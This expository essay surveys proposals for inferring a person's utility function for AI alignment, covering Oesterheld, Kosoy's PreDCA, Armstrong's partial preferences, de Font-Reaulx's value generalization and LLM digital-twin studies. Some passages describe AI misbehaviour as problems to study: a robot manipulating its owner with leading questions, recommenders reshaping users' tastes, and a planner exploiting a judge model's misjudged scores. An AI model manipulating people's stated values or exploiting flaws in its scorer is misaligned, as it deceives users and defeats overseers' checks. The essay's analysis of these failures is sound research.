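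The inputs are a complete history of the universe and the two probability distributions. The normative assumption is the rational designer, an idea that comes from the philosopher Daniel Dennett's intentional stance, the practice of predicting a system's behaviour by treating it as a rational agent with beliefs and goals. Oesterheld only imagines that the object has a true utility function, and doesn't claim that the method discovers a hidden fact. The object's welfare is an average over all possible utility functions, weighted by their probabilities.

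Oesterheld then adds up the welfare of every object at every moment to get a goal for the whole universe. This sum requires a common scale, because u and 2u represent the same preferences but count differently when added. Summing also means that huge numbers of trivial objects could outweigh people. Someone who wanted only one person's utility function could skip the sum, but would still need particle-level data and a way to compute an average over every possible utility function. The rational designer also needs a decision theory, and philosophers haven't agreed on one.

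### A thermostat in two houses

We can see how much these definitions differ by applying them to a thermostat. The thermostat compares a thermometer reading, r, with a setting, t, and closes a switch when r is below t.

In the winter house, the thermostat controls a heater, and the room loses heat whenever the heater is off. In the summer house, an identical thermostat controls an air conditioner, and the room gains heat whenever the air conditioner is off. The room is slightly too cool at the start of half the hours and slightly too warm at the start of the other half. If the heater or air conditioner is correctly switched on or off, the room is comfortable for that hour, and otherwise it is uncomfortable.

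| Device | Comfortable hours, winter house | Comfortable hours, summer house |
|---|---|---|
| On when cool, off when warm (the thermostat) | 100% | 0% |
| Off when cool, on when warm | 0% | 100% |
| Always on | 50% | 50% |
| Always off | 50% | 50% |

This example assumes three hypotheses with equal prior probabilities: the thermostat wants comfort, it wants discomfort, or it is indifferent. It also assumes that the imaginary designer picks one of the four devices by softmax choice, with b = 4 and utility equal to the share of hours that are comfortable or uncomfortable, whichever the designer wants. In the winter house, a designer who wants comfort picks the thermostat 78% of the time, one who wants discomfort picks it 1.4% of the time, and an indifferent one picks it 25% of the time. Bayes' theorem then gives a 75% probability that the thermostat wants comfort, 1% that it wants discomfort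 and 24% that it is indifferent.

In the summer house the first two figures swap, so the thermostat probably wants discomfort, although it has exactly the same parts.

Ku's approach should give the same answer in both houses, because the content of a system's beliefs and preferences depends on its internal processes. The simplest systems refer only to their own sensory states, so we might credit both thermostats with wanting their reading to reach t and assuming, by design, that closing the switch raises it. In the summer house this assumption is false. Someone who wanted to help that thermostat would rewire it under Ku's approach but leave it alone under Oesterheld's.

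The answer from Bayes' theorem also depends on what the imaginary designer knows. If the designer thought the two houses equally likely, they would expect 50% of hours to be comfortable with any device, and we would learn nothing about the thermostat's goal by observing it. So the choice of environments is a normative assumption too. This choice matters for people because their appetites developed when sugar was scarce, and many now live in cities full of cheap sweets. A sweet tooth looks like a desire for nourishment if we judge it by its effects in the old environment, but it may look like a desire for tooth decay in the new one.

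### The goal an agent is best at pursuing

A measure of intelligence normally scores how well an agent pursues a given goal. The mathematician Vanessa Kosoy uses such a measure to infer an agent's goal, by looking for the one that the agent pursues most intelligently.

One way to measure this is to count how few other policies would do as well. If Pr(U) is the probability that a randomly drawn policy does at least as well as the agent by the standard of U, the agent's score is

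g(U) = −log₂ Pr(U).

In the winter house, only one of the four devices produces as much comfort as the thermostat, so if the devices are equally likely, g is 2 bits for comfort. All four produce at least as much discomfort as the thermostat, so g is 0 for discomfort.

This score alone would allow contrived goals, so the definition favours simple ones. The weight of a utility function is proportional to

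2^(−K(U)) / Pr(U) = 2^(g(U) − K(U)),

where K(U) is the length of its shortest description in bits.

Suppose a shopper passes 20 shelves, each with one red item and one green item, and always takes the red one. A random policy would match her choices with a probability of 1 in 2^20, so g is 20 both for "wants red things" and for "wants exactly these 20 items in this order". If the first description takes 10 bits and the second takes 30, the first gets about a million times the weight. The definition therefore gives little weight to utility functions that fit a shopping record but can't predict the next purchase.

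It also rules out the claim that she loves green things and always fails to get them. Every policy gets at least as many green items as she does, so g is 0, and this function, with a 10-bit description, also gets about a millionth of the weight. But the definition does this only by assuming that people mostly want what they are good at getting. This normative assumption can fail for someone whose biases reliably produce a result she hates.

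Christiano criticised an early version of the idea with the example of a committee. Suppose two colleagues could meet on Monday, which is worth 3 to each, but they misunderstand each other and settle on Friday, which is worth 2 to each. If we ask which goal the committee pursued most effectively, the answer may be a preference for Fridays. Kosoy replied that a committee that cooperates efficiently acts as if it maximised a weighted sum of its members' utilities. But real committees often don't cooperate efficiently, and Christiano thought assuming they did would avoid the hard part of the problem.

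Kosoy responded by treating irrationality as a result of limited computing power and mistaken starting beliefs. Suppose a man begins with 90% confidence that homeopathy works better than conventional medicine. He takes the homeopathic pill if he has no time to think, but given time, he works out what a controlled trial implies and takes the conventional one. The method can attribute the same goal to him in both cases, to take whichever pill works. His inferred utility function then favours the conventional pill, even if he usually takes the homeopathic one.

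This handles one kind of mistake well, but an analyst now has to infer both the person's goal and mistaken beliefs from the same data. Kosoy acknowledged that this could lead to overfitting. The more odd beliefs the method allows, the more utility functions will fit the data.

Later exchanges exposed some technical problems. *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda*, Kosoy's programme for a mathematical theory of intelligent agents, includes the conjecture that a sufficiently capable agent has an essentially unique utility function. A reader asked whether the function could be changed for situations the agent never reaches, and Kosoy agreed that this made the conjecture false as stated. If an agent never takes a certain action, we can set the utility of everything that would follow it to zero, and the agent's policy may still be optimal. The woman's utility function could therefore be wrong about all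 the lives she chose not to lead.

Another reader argued that some highly capable agents would get low scores. A program that searches for the best way to maximise U can be short, because it needs only a description of U and a fixed amount of search code. A measure that compares performance with program length would therefore give it a low score even if it performed well. Kosoy already regarded that version of the measure as a toy model for this reason, and expected a realistic one to account for how long programs run.

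### Finding the person inside a model of the universe

These scores assume that someone has already separated the agent from its surroundings. Kosoy and Appel, in *Infra-Bayesian physicalism*, propose a way for an AI system to find agents in a physical universe. Their main tool, the bridge transform, takes a hypothesis about physics and computation and determines which computations the universe is running. Kosoy built a protocol on this, first called PreDCA and later Physicalist Superimitation:

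1. For each hypothesis about the universe, find the programs that it is running and pick out the agents among them.
2. Keep the agents that could have prevented the AI system from existing, such as the person who switched it on. Kosoy calls these precursors.
3. Discard any hypothesis with a precursor that is clearly not a human, an animal or an earlier AI system. Such a precursor suggests that the hypothesis describes a simulation run by someone hostile.
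4. Decide which remaining precursors are human, infer their utility functions, and maximise some combination of them.

The AI system can't make its task easier by changing what people want, because the precursors were running before it existed. This avoids the problem of recommender systems that score well by altering their users' tastes. The system would also keep to people's earlier preferences if they later changed their minds for good reasons, unless those preferences already allowed for such changes.

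Kosoy was mainly concerned that the definition of a precursor might have serious holes, and that she had no concrete plan for a classifier that recognises humans. Also, once the system was confident it had found the right people, it would defer to them only as far as their inferred utility functions required. When a group proposed a project on the protocol, she called its scope extremely ambitious. The group replied that it planned to run tests only in a toy setting.

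*Measuring Goal-Directedness* (2024) proposes a simpler measure, based on how accurately we can predict a decision by assuming that it serves a given utility function. The paper's code works on Markov decision processes small enough to list every state in a table. A researcher could use it on the worker who chooses whether to retrain, but a brain has far too many states to list.

### Assembling partial preferences

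Armstrong, who had helped to prove that behaviour alone can't reveal preferences, proposed in 2019 to look for them in people's mental models. The Future of Life Institute's *Synthesizing a human's preferences into a utility function with Stuart Armstrong* (2019), a podcast interview, gives the example of someone who wants a friend to come to the cinema with her. She pictures the film, herself and the friend, and labels the version with the friend as better. Armstrong calls this a partial preference because it covers only a small part of the world.

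His procedure collects these judgements from a person's brain and combines them into one utility function. According to *Some comments on Stuart Armstrong's research agenda v0.9*, it sorts them by level and starts at the top, updating its rules after each level. Suppose a woman wants the judgements she makes in anger to count for less. This is a preference about her preferences, so the procedure handles it first and then gives less weight to what she wanted while angry.

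When she has no strong views about how to combine her preferences, the procedure uses default rules. It adds up preferences about the world, but treats preferences about her own identity more gently because Armstrong thinks they are more fragile. Suppose she wants to be honest and loyal, with weights of 0.6 and 0.4, and has to divide her effort between them. If we add 0.6 times her effort on honesty to 0.4 times her effort on loyalty, the best plan is to give up loyalty completely. If we take the square root of each effort before weighting it, the best plan puts 69% of her effort into honesty and 31% into loyalty. Other rules are possible, but the square root avoids losing too much of any part of her identity, as Armstrong wants.

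These rules are normative assumptions, and so is the claim that a person prefers what she pictures as better. The claim has some appeal, because when people lie about what they want, what they say differs from what they are picturing. But someone may sincerely picture a new job as wonderful and then hate it.

Armstrong avoids requiring the result to be a reflective equilibrium, a state in which a person's preferences fully agree with her standards for them. In the Future of Life Institute interview, he points out that a person with no preferences at all would be in equilibrium. He fears that a search for consistency would discard much of what people care about, and he sees no reason why a brain shaped by evolution should have a simple equilibrium. Ku, however, suspects that people's own standards amount to some version of reflective equilibrium. The two methods could therefore simplify a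 person's values to very different extents, even when given the same complete model of her brain.

A complete model also can't supply preferences that she doesn't have. Armstrong gives the example of an elected leader who begins to act like a dictator. People have views about tyranny and about respecting elections, but this case partly fits both, and they may never have considered anything like it. The default rules will still produce an answer, so Armstrong recommends avoiding futures so strange that people's moral categories no longer apply.

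In practice, the first obstacle is reading the mental models. In the cinema example, researchers would need to find the person's picture of an evening, and the label that marks it as better, in a recording of her neurons. They have no general method for doing this.

### Whether knowing the internals helps

Armstrong later separated three kinds of access to an agent, and the thermostat makes the differences easy to see:

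- With black-box access, we can put the thermostat in any situation and observe what it does. We learn that the switch closes in the cold.
- With white-box access, we can also inspect the mechanism. We find two stored numbers, r and t, and a circuit that closes the switch when r is smaller.
- With structured white-box access, we also know what the parts mean. The number r is a belief about the temperature, t is a preference and the circuit selects actions.

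A perfect brain scan provides white-box access, but a utility function requires the labels.

Many mechanisms could produce the same behaviour, and Armstrong thinks favouring simpler ones is a good way to choose between them. If we can open the thermostat, we don't need to choose. But simplicity doesn't help much with choosing the labels. If we call t the belief and r the preference, the switch in the summer house starts the air conditioner whenever the thermostat "believes" the room is warmer than it "wants". If we swap the labels, the badly wired thermostat looks perfectly rational.

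We could just as easily make the labels meaningless by treating the beliefs and preferences as mere wires and calling everything else the action selector. This labelling needs fewer boundaries between the parts, so a rule that favours simplicity will tend to select it, and it again describes the person as a creature of habit.

To do better, we need assumptions about what preferences are like. Armstrong suggests, for example, that they change more slowly than beliefs. This excludes the swapped labels, because r changes all day and t changes only when someone turns the dial. For people, he would add others, such as that a sudden change in preferences usually accompanies a personal crisis. We can't learn these assumptions from the recordings, because we need them to interpret the recordings.

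Some readers were more optimistic. Programs are often shorter when they have reusable parts, and separating goals from methods can make a description simpler. When hockey teams change ends between periods, a description that records which goal each team is attacking needs only one small edit, while a list of habits would need rewriting. An AI system that wanted to predict people efficiently might therefore model them as having something like preferences without being told to. Armstrong agreed that this was possible, but doubted that the most useful division for prediction would separate preferences from everything else. He regarded it as a question for experiments. A few assumptions might be enough to sort a brain into sensible parts, or beliefs, preferences and biases might be so entangled that even many examples wouldn't separate them.

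One common reason to attribute wants to people is that it helps us predict them, but a computer that could simulate every neuron would predict them better without attributing wants. A critic of Ku's project therefore asked who the "best explanation" of a brain is best for, and suggested that an AI system should model people by those people's own standards for what counts as a want. Those standards would then be another input to the definition of a person's utility function.

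The brain model may also have no single part that we could label as the utility function. An old mechanical thermostat, for example, doesn't store the temperature it maintains as a number. It has a strip of two metals that bends as it cools until it touches a contact. The temperature at which they touch depends on the metals, the strip's thickness and length, and the contact's position. We can calculate that temperature from these and call it the thermostat's goal, but no single component contains it.

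## Whether estimating values is as hard as specifying them

Alignment researchers became interested in estimating human values partly because writing them down looked too hard. Yudkowsky (2007), in *Fake Utility Functions*, complains of constantly meeting people who think they know a very simple utility function that would make a superintelligent machine safe. Armstrong (2015), in *Motivated Value Selection*, says that coding values directly into an AI system is very challenging because mistakes could have serious consequences, and describes an alternative in which the system learns values as it develops, much as children do. Critics suspect that this only moves the difficulty elsewhere.

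### A definition without a construction

In a 2014 online discussion, one participant proposed a mathematical operator that would take a digital record of any agent, such as an uploaded brain or a set of chat logs, and return the agent's utility function. It would work on animals and other AI systems as well as people. A critic replied that nobody would know how to build it. Even with a file describing every neuron in someone's brain and a simulator that predicted what the brain would do, the critic saw no way to derive a utility function.

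The critic's argument has three premises:

1. Engineers who want an AI system to maximise a person's utility function need a construction, meaning a procedure that produces the function.
2. Nobody has such a procedure, even given complete data about the person's brain.
3. Finding one may be as hard as the original problem of giving an AI system good values.

The proposer rejected the first premise, arguing that an advanced AI system would take the definition as its input and estimate whatever it couldn't calculate, probably by some kind of random sampling. *Formalizing value extrapolation* defends Christiano's definition in the same way, and adds that such a system could start on weak hardware.

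Chess programs already work a little like this. A position is winning if one side can force a win with perfect play, and no computer can work this out for most positions. Programs estimate it instead, and they play better than any person. But their programmers can check the estimates against the results of finished games, and against databases that give the exact result for nearly every position with seven pieces or fewer. A system that estimated a person's utility function from a formula would have nothing comparable to check against. We could test the formula on simpler agents, for example by confirming that it identifies winning as a chess program's goal. Passing would be encouraging, but it might not show that the formula works for people, whose goals nobody programmed.

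The first premise is also closer to the truth for current training methods. Reinforcement learning needs a number for each attempt, such as a test result or a score from a model trained on ratings, and a formula that nobody can evaluate doesn't provide one. The proposer conceded that if an AI design accepts only certain kinds of utility functions, converting the definition into one of them could be very difficult.

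The second premise is true of whole brains but too strong for narrow tasks, where methods such as route planning from recorded trips already work. Another participant thought the critic hadn't gone far enough, because people don't have utility functions. For example, someone on holiday may pay to learn early whether she got a job, even though she can't act on the news until she returns. Under standard expected utility theory, information that can't affect a decision has no value.

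The proposer answered that uncertainty makes her nervous. If being calm for a week is worth 30 coins to her, paying 20 coins for the news is sensible. Counting her calm as part of the outcome makes her choice fit a utility function, but an analyst who may add any state of mind to the outcomes can explain almost any choice. *Applying utility functions to humans considered harmful* grants that an extremely complicated utility function could model a person's preferences, but points out that infinitely many other models could too. It recommends choosing the most useful one, with the fewest misleading assumptions.

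The proposer also compared people to a chess program that sometimes searches ten moves ahead and sometimes gives check whenever it can, so that its moves are imperfect but its goal is clearly to win. That seems right because we know what chess programs are for. If a programmer had wanted a machine that gives as many checks as possible, and had added the search to make its games last longer, the quick rule would express the goal and the search would only be a means to it.

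### Four kinds of difficulty

The third premise compares how hard two problems are without defining a measure of difficulty. Estimating values could be hard because someone has to supply a lot of information or make philosophical choices, because it takes a lot of computation, or because mistakes are hard to notice.

Recognizing what one values generally takes less information than stating it. Suppose we have a million candidate utility functions, and one of them is the woman's. She may be unable to write it down, but if each answer she gives rules out half of the remaining candidates, 20 questions are enough to find it. If one answer in ten is wrong, the information-theoretic minimum is about 38 questions. But someone must first produce the list, and if her real utility function isn't on it, her answers will lead to the wrong one.

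A short list of numbers can describe a person's utility function only under assumptions about how features combine. Twenty yes-or-no features, such as whether a home has a garden, can combine in about a million ways. If each feature adds a fixed amount of utility, an estimator needs 20 numbers to value every home. If pairs of features also interact, so that a garden matters more in a home with a dog, it needs another 190, one for each pair. Without any assumptions, it needs a separate number for every combination.

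**Computation.** Estimating a utility function is often computationally harder than specifying one directly. A computer can easily evaluate a utility function that counts paperclips, even though it is a terrible goal. The operator proposed in 2014 would look for the goal that an agent pursues most intelligently, so it needs a measure of intelligence. *Intelligence Metrics and Decision Theories* reviews one well-known measure, from the AI researchers Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter, which averages an agent's performance over randomly generated environments. The programs that generate those environments can use unlimited computing power, so simulating them takes an extremely large amount of computation on average. Even if we limit the length of an agent's program, finding the most intelligent program of that length seems to be uncomputable in general.

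The same article argues that a good measure shouldn't be like this. Natural selection produced intelligent people using limited computing resources, so it must have been able to distinguish more intelligent agents from less intelligent ones with little computation. This is a reason to hope for a measure of intelligence that takes less computation, but it gives less hope for measuring goals, since evolution selected for the results of people's behaviour, which didn't require identifying what they wanted.

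Specifying and estimating a utility function both require philosophical choices, although estimation can hide them. *Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values* (de Font-Reaulx, 2025) describes a person who values smoking only because he falsely believes that it has little effect on his health. Specifying his utility function would require deciding how much smoking should count, while estimating it would require deciding whether to use his present beliefs or the ones he would hold if he were better informed. The data can't settle which beliefs to use, because his behaviour and brain activity are the same whichever the estimator chooses.

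A participant in the 2014 discussion gave an example in which the choice is circular. Suppose an AI system replaces everyone with one endlessly repeated recording of a marvellous experience. We would object that pleasure shouldn't override all our other values. That objection is a preference about our preferences, so the system will respect it only if its designers have already given such preferences priority. Someone likewise has to supply a standard for what counts as a mistake, because of the theorem that behaviour fits every reward function.

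A commenter in *Is designing “consider the designer’s ideals” in an AI difficult?* asks what to make of an AI system that scans someone's brain and infers different values from the ones she thinks she has. The system's estimate may be more accurate than hers, or the system may have a bug. The discussion suggests that nobody would trust such a system without decades of experience showing that scans give better results than introspection.

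Counting how often the scanner and the woman disagree isn't enough to find out which is more accurate. Suppose the scanner is wrong about 5% of yes-or-no questions and the woman is wrong about 10%, independently of each other. They will disagree on 14% of questions, and the scanner will be right in about two-thirds of those cases. If the error rates were swapped, they would still disagree on 14% of questions, but she would be right in about two-thirds of those cases. We would need further evidence, such as whether she later regrets following the scanner's advice, and would have to assume that her regrets are reliable enough to use.

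A written utility function is easier to inspect than a learned one. A reader could see that it gives no weight to friendship, for example, whereas the same omission in a neural network with billions of parameters might go unnoticed for years. But a system that keeps learning, unlike a fixed function, can correct some omissions when people object.

Learning also introduces an error that a fixed function avoids. Armstrong calls it motivated value selection, and it arises when an agent has reasons to prefer learning some values over others. Suppose a robot can earn 10 points if its owner says that she values tidiness and 2 if she says that she values good food. If she would otherwise say food, the robot gains 8 points by asking a leading question that gets her to say tidiness. Armstrong's remedy is an "indifferent" agent, which has nothing to gain from influencing the answer. We could give the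 robot 8 extra points when she chooses food, so that both answers are worth 10. This removes the robot's reason to manipulate her, but her answer may still be wrong.

### What language models learned from text

Language models have greatly reduced how much information developers have to supply. People have written a great deal about what they want, what they regret and how they think others should behave, and a model trained to predict this text learns much of it. For example, developers don't have to write a rule that a system asked to fetch coffee shouldn't knock over a child on the way.

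In 2023 the researcher Matthew Barnett argued that GPT-4, then OpenAI's most capable model, had undermined an older worry about alignment. As he read them, some researchers had expected it to be very hard to produce an explicit function that judged outcomes about as well as a person does. GPT-4 could read a description of an outcome and give a sensible judgement of whether it was good, so developers could use its answers as something close to that function. Barnett claimed only that one part of the problem had turned out to be easier than expected, not that alignment was solved.

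Yudkowsky replied that he had always expected a sufficiently capable AI system to understand human values. He thinks the hard part is making the system pursue them. A con artist, for example, may understand his victim's wishes very well without wanting to fulfil them. One form of Barnett's claim still holds despite this reply, because a function that people can consult is useful even if the model that computes it has no goals of its own. But a developer would still have to train another system to pursue the outcomes that the function rates highly, and that system might learn to pursue something else.

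A separate problem is that a language model's accuracy in conversation is weak evidence that its scores are safe to maximise. Suppose a model judges 999 plans in 1,000 correctly and gives the other one an absurdly high score. Someone who asks it about a few plans will probably be satisfied. A planner that searches a million plans for the highest score will find about 1,000 misjudged ones and choose one of them.

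Knowing what people generally value is also easier than knowing what one person wants. In 2024 Joon Sung Park and colleagues interviewed 1,052 Americans for two hours each, then gave a language model each transcript and had it answer survey questions as that person would. The model matched about 69% of people's answers to the General Social Survey. People who retook the survey two weeks later matched about 81% of their own earlier answers, so the model did 85% as well as the people themselves. Models given only demographic facts did about 71% as well as the people, so the interviews added information about individuals that demographics didn't provide.

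A 2025 study by Tianyi Peng, Olivier Toubia and colleagues was less encouraging. They built "digital twins" of people from their answers to more than 500 questions and tested the twins in 19 new studies. Across 164 outcomes, the average correlation between the twins' answers and the real people's answers was only about 0.2. If both sets of answers follow bell curves, comparing two people's twins at that correlation would correctly identify which person scored higher about 56% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

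High accuracy and a low correlation are compatible because people share many opinions. If 80% of people answer yes to a question, a model that always predicts yes will be right 80% of the time without using any information about the individual. The correlation is the more relevant measure for estimating an individual's utility function. Both studies used models that developers have since replaced, and newer ones may do better. But both tested answers to questions that researchers thought to ask, which cover a small part of what a person cares about.

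### Values that nobody has shown

De Font-Reaulx calls this last difficulty the value generalization problem. He represents a value as a pair ⟨o, v⟩, where o is an outcome and v is how good the person would judge it to be if she encountered it, so she can have values about things she has never considered. For instance, he doesn't want a scorpion in his bedroom, but he has never had to run away from one. Even if an AI system learned every value he had ever shown, it would still have to infer the rest.

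Statistics from other people can help estimate some of a person's values. Spotify recommends bands that a listener has never heard by using the tastes of similar listeners. De Font-Reaulx expects this to fail in very personal situations, and for new technologies or disasters that nobody has experienced. Estimating values also gets harder as AI systems become more capable. A system that picks the next song only needs estimates of how people value songs, while one that can affect the whole economy needs estimates for a vast range of outcomes.

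His solution is to infer values from other values. We can be confident that a complete stranger doesn't want a scorpion in his bedroom, because we assume that he values his health and know what scorpions do. De Font-Reaulx therefore rejects the claim that human values are irreducibly complex. Many of them follow from more basic values together with beliefs about cause and effect:

V(o) = r(o) + Σ Impact(o, xᵢ)

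Impact(o, x) = [V(x)P(x|o) + V(¬x)P(¬x|o)] − [V(x)P(x|¬o) + V(¬x)P(¬x|¬o)]

Here r(o) is the value of o for its own sake, ¬ means "not", each xᵢ is an outcome that o affects, and the probabilities are the person's own beliefs. The impact is the difference o makes to the expected value of x.

De Font-Reaulx gives the example of Miriam, who gets a flu vaccine. Suppose catching flu is worth −100 to her, avoiding it 0, and the injection itself −1. She thinks her chance of flu is 4% with the vaccine and 10% without it. The vaccine's impact is −4 − (−10) = 6, and adding the −1 for the injection makes being vaccinated worth 5 to her. If she learned that she was already immune, the impact would be 0 and being vaccinated would be worth −1.

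This simple version can make a correlation look like a cause. Someone who hates rain would appear to dislike umbrellas, because rain is more likely on days when people carry them. The fuller version avoids this by using the probability of each consequence if someone brought o about. Each xᵢ must also be a direct consequence. If flu makes Miriam miss work, the −100 already includes the missed work, and listing it separately would count it twice.

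De Font-Reaulx thinks inverse reinforcement learning has neglected this structure. An observer who saw Miriam get vaccinated might think she wanted the vaccination for its own sake, and so fail to infer that she wants to avoid flu. The standard methods can avoid this mistake if the observer's model includes flu. But a utility function that assigns numbers to "vaccinated" and "free of flu" doesn't record that she wants to be vaccinated in order to avoid flu.

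The proposal is most convincing for outcomes like the scorpion, which threaten almost everything that people care about. In many other new outcomes, basic values conflict. Suppose we estimate that a new drug is worth +6 to someone because it would make her calmer and −5 because it would make her less ambitious, for a total of +1. If she values ambition 30% more than we estimated, the −5 should be −6.5, and the drug would be bad for her. So an error too small to affect any familiar choice could reverse the conclusion about an unfamiliar one.

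Inferring some values from others reduces the number that an estimator has to learn directly, perhaps by a lot, but it still has to learn the basic values that no others explain. De Font-Reaulx's own list of things that people value includes burgers, the preservation of the tiger and Liverpool scoring. Knowing that a man enjoys excitement and belonging to a group might explain why he supports a football team, but it won't reveal which one.

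### Whether preferences are the right target

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues object to the goal both approaches share. They think most alignment work assumes that a utility function can represent a person's values, and that a system should maximise either that person's utility or some combination of everyone's. In their view, people construct preferences from reasons and values, often when they face a decision. A friend who knows only that a woman prefers one job to another knows less than a friend who knows that she finds the other job dishonest.

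They also argue that some values may be incommensurable, which means that no common scale measures them. Suppose a woman can become a musician or a lawyer and doesn't prefer either. If the two careers had equal utility, a small rise in the lawyer's salary would make her prefer law. If she still has no preference after the rise, assigning each career a single utility number can't represent her attitude.

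Other representations allow options to be incomparable. One gives each option a range of utilities, and a person prefers one option to another only if its whole range is higher. If music has a range of 4 to 9 and law a range of 5 to 8, she has no preference between them, and raising law to 5.1 to 8.1 doesn't change this. These ranges describe her more faithfully, but an estimator has to find two numbers for each option. It also has to distinguish real incomparability from ordinary indecision, and both may look like hesitation.

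Zhi-Xuan and colleagues conclude that learning a reward function is suitable only for narrow tasks in which people are willing to trade their values off on one scale. For other tasks, they want AI systems to follow standards that suit their social roles, such as the standards of a good assistant, and they want the people affected to negotiate those standards. They describe their paper as a broad critical review whose arguments are relatively brief and aren't meant to be decisive.

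Having an assistant follow agreed standards would reduce some of the difficulties, because the assistant wouldn't need a number for every possible future of the world. People can publish the standards, and a user who knows that her assistant must not deceive her can complain when it does, without knowing her own utility function. The philosophical choices would remain, but people would make them openly through negotiation instead of leaving them implicit in a choice model.

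However, role-based standards can't fully replace estimation. A good travel assistant still has to find out whether a client prefers museums or beaches, probably from her past trips and her answers to questions. It can also ask before booking anything expensive, so a bad estimate may waste only a few minutes of her time. General standards are less help when they conflict, as when she asks the assistant to book a trip that it expects her to regret. Whoever writes the standards would then have to say whether a good assistant follows her request or its own estimate of what she will later want.
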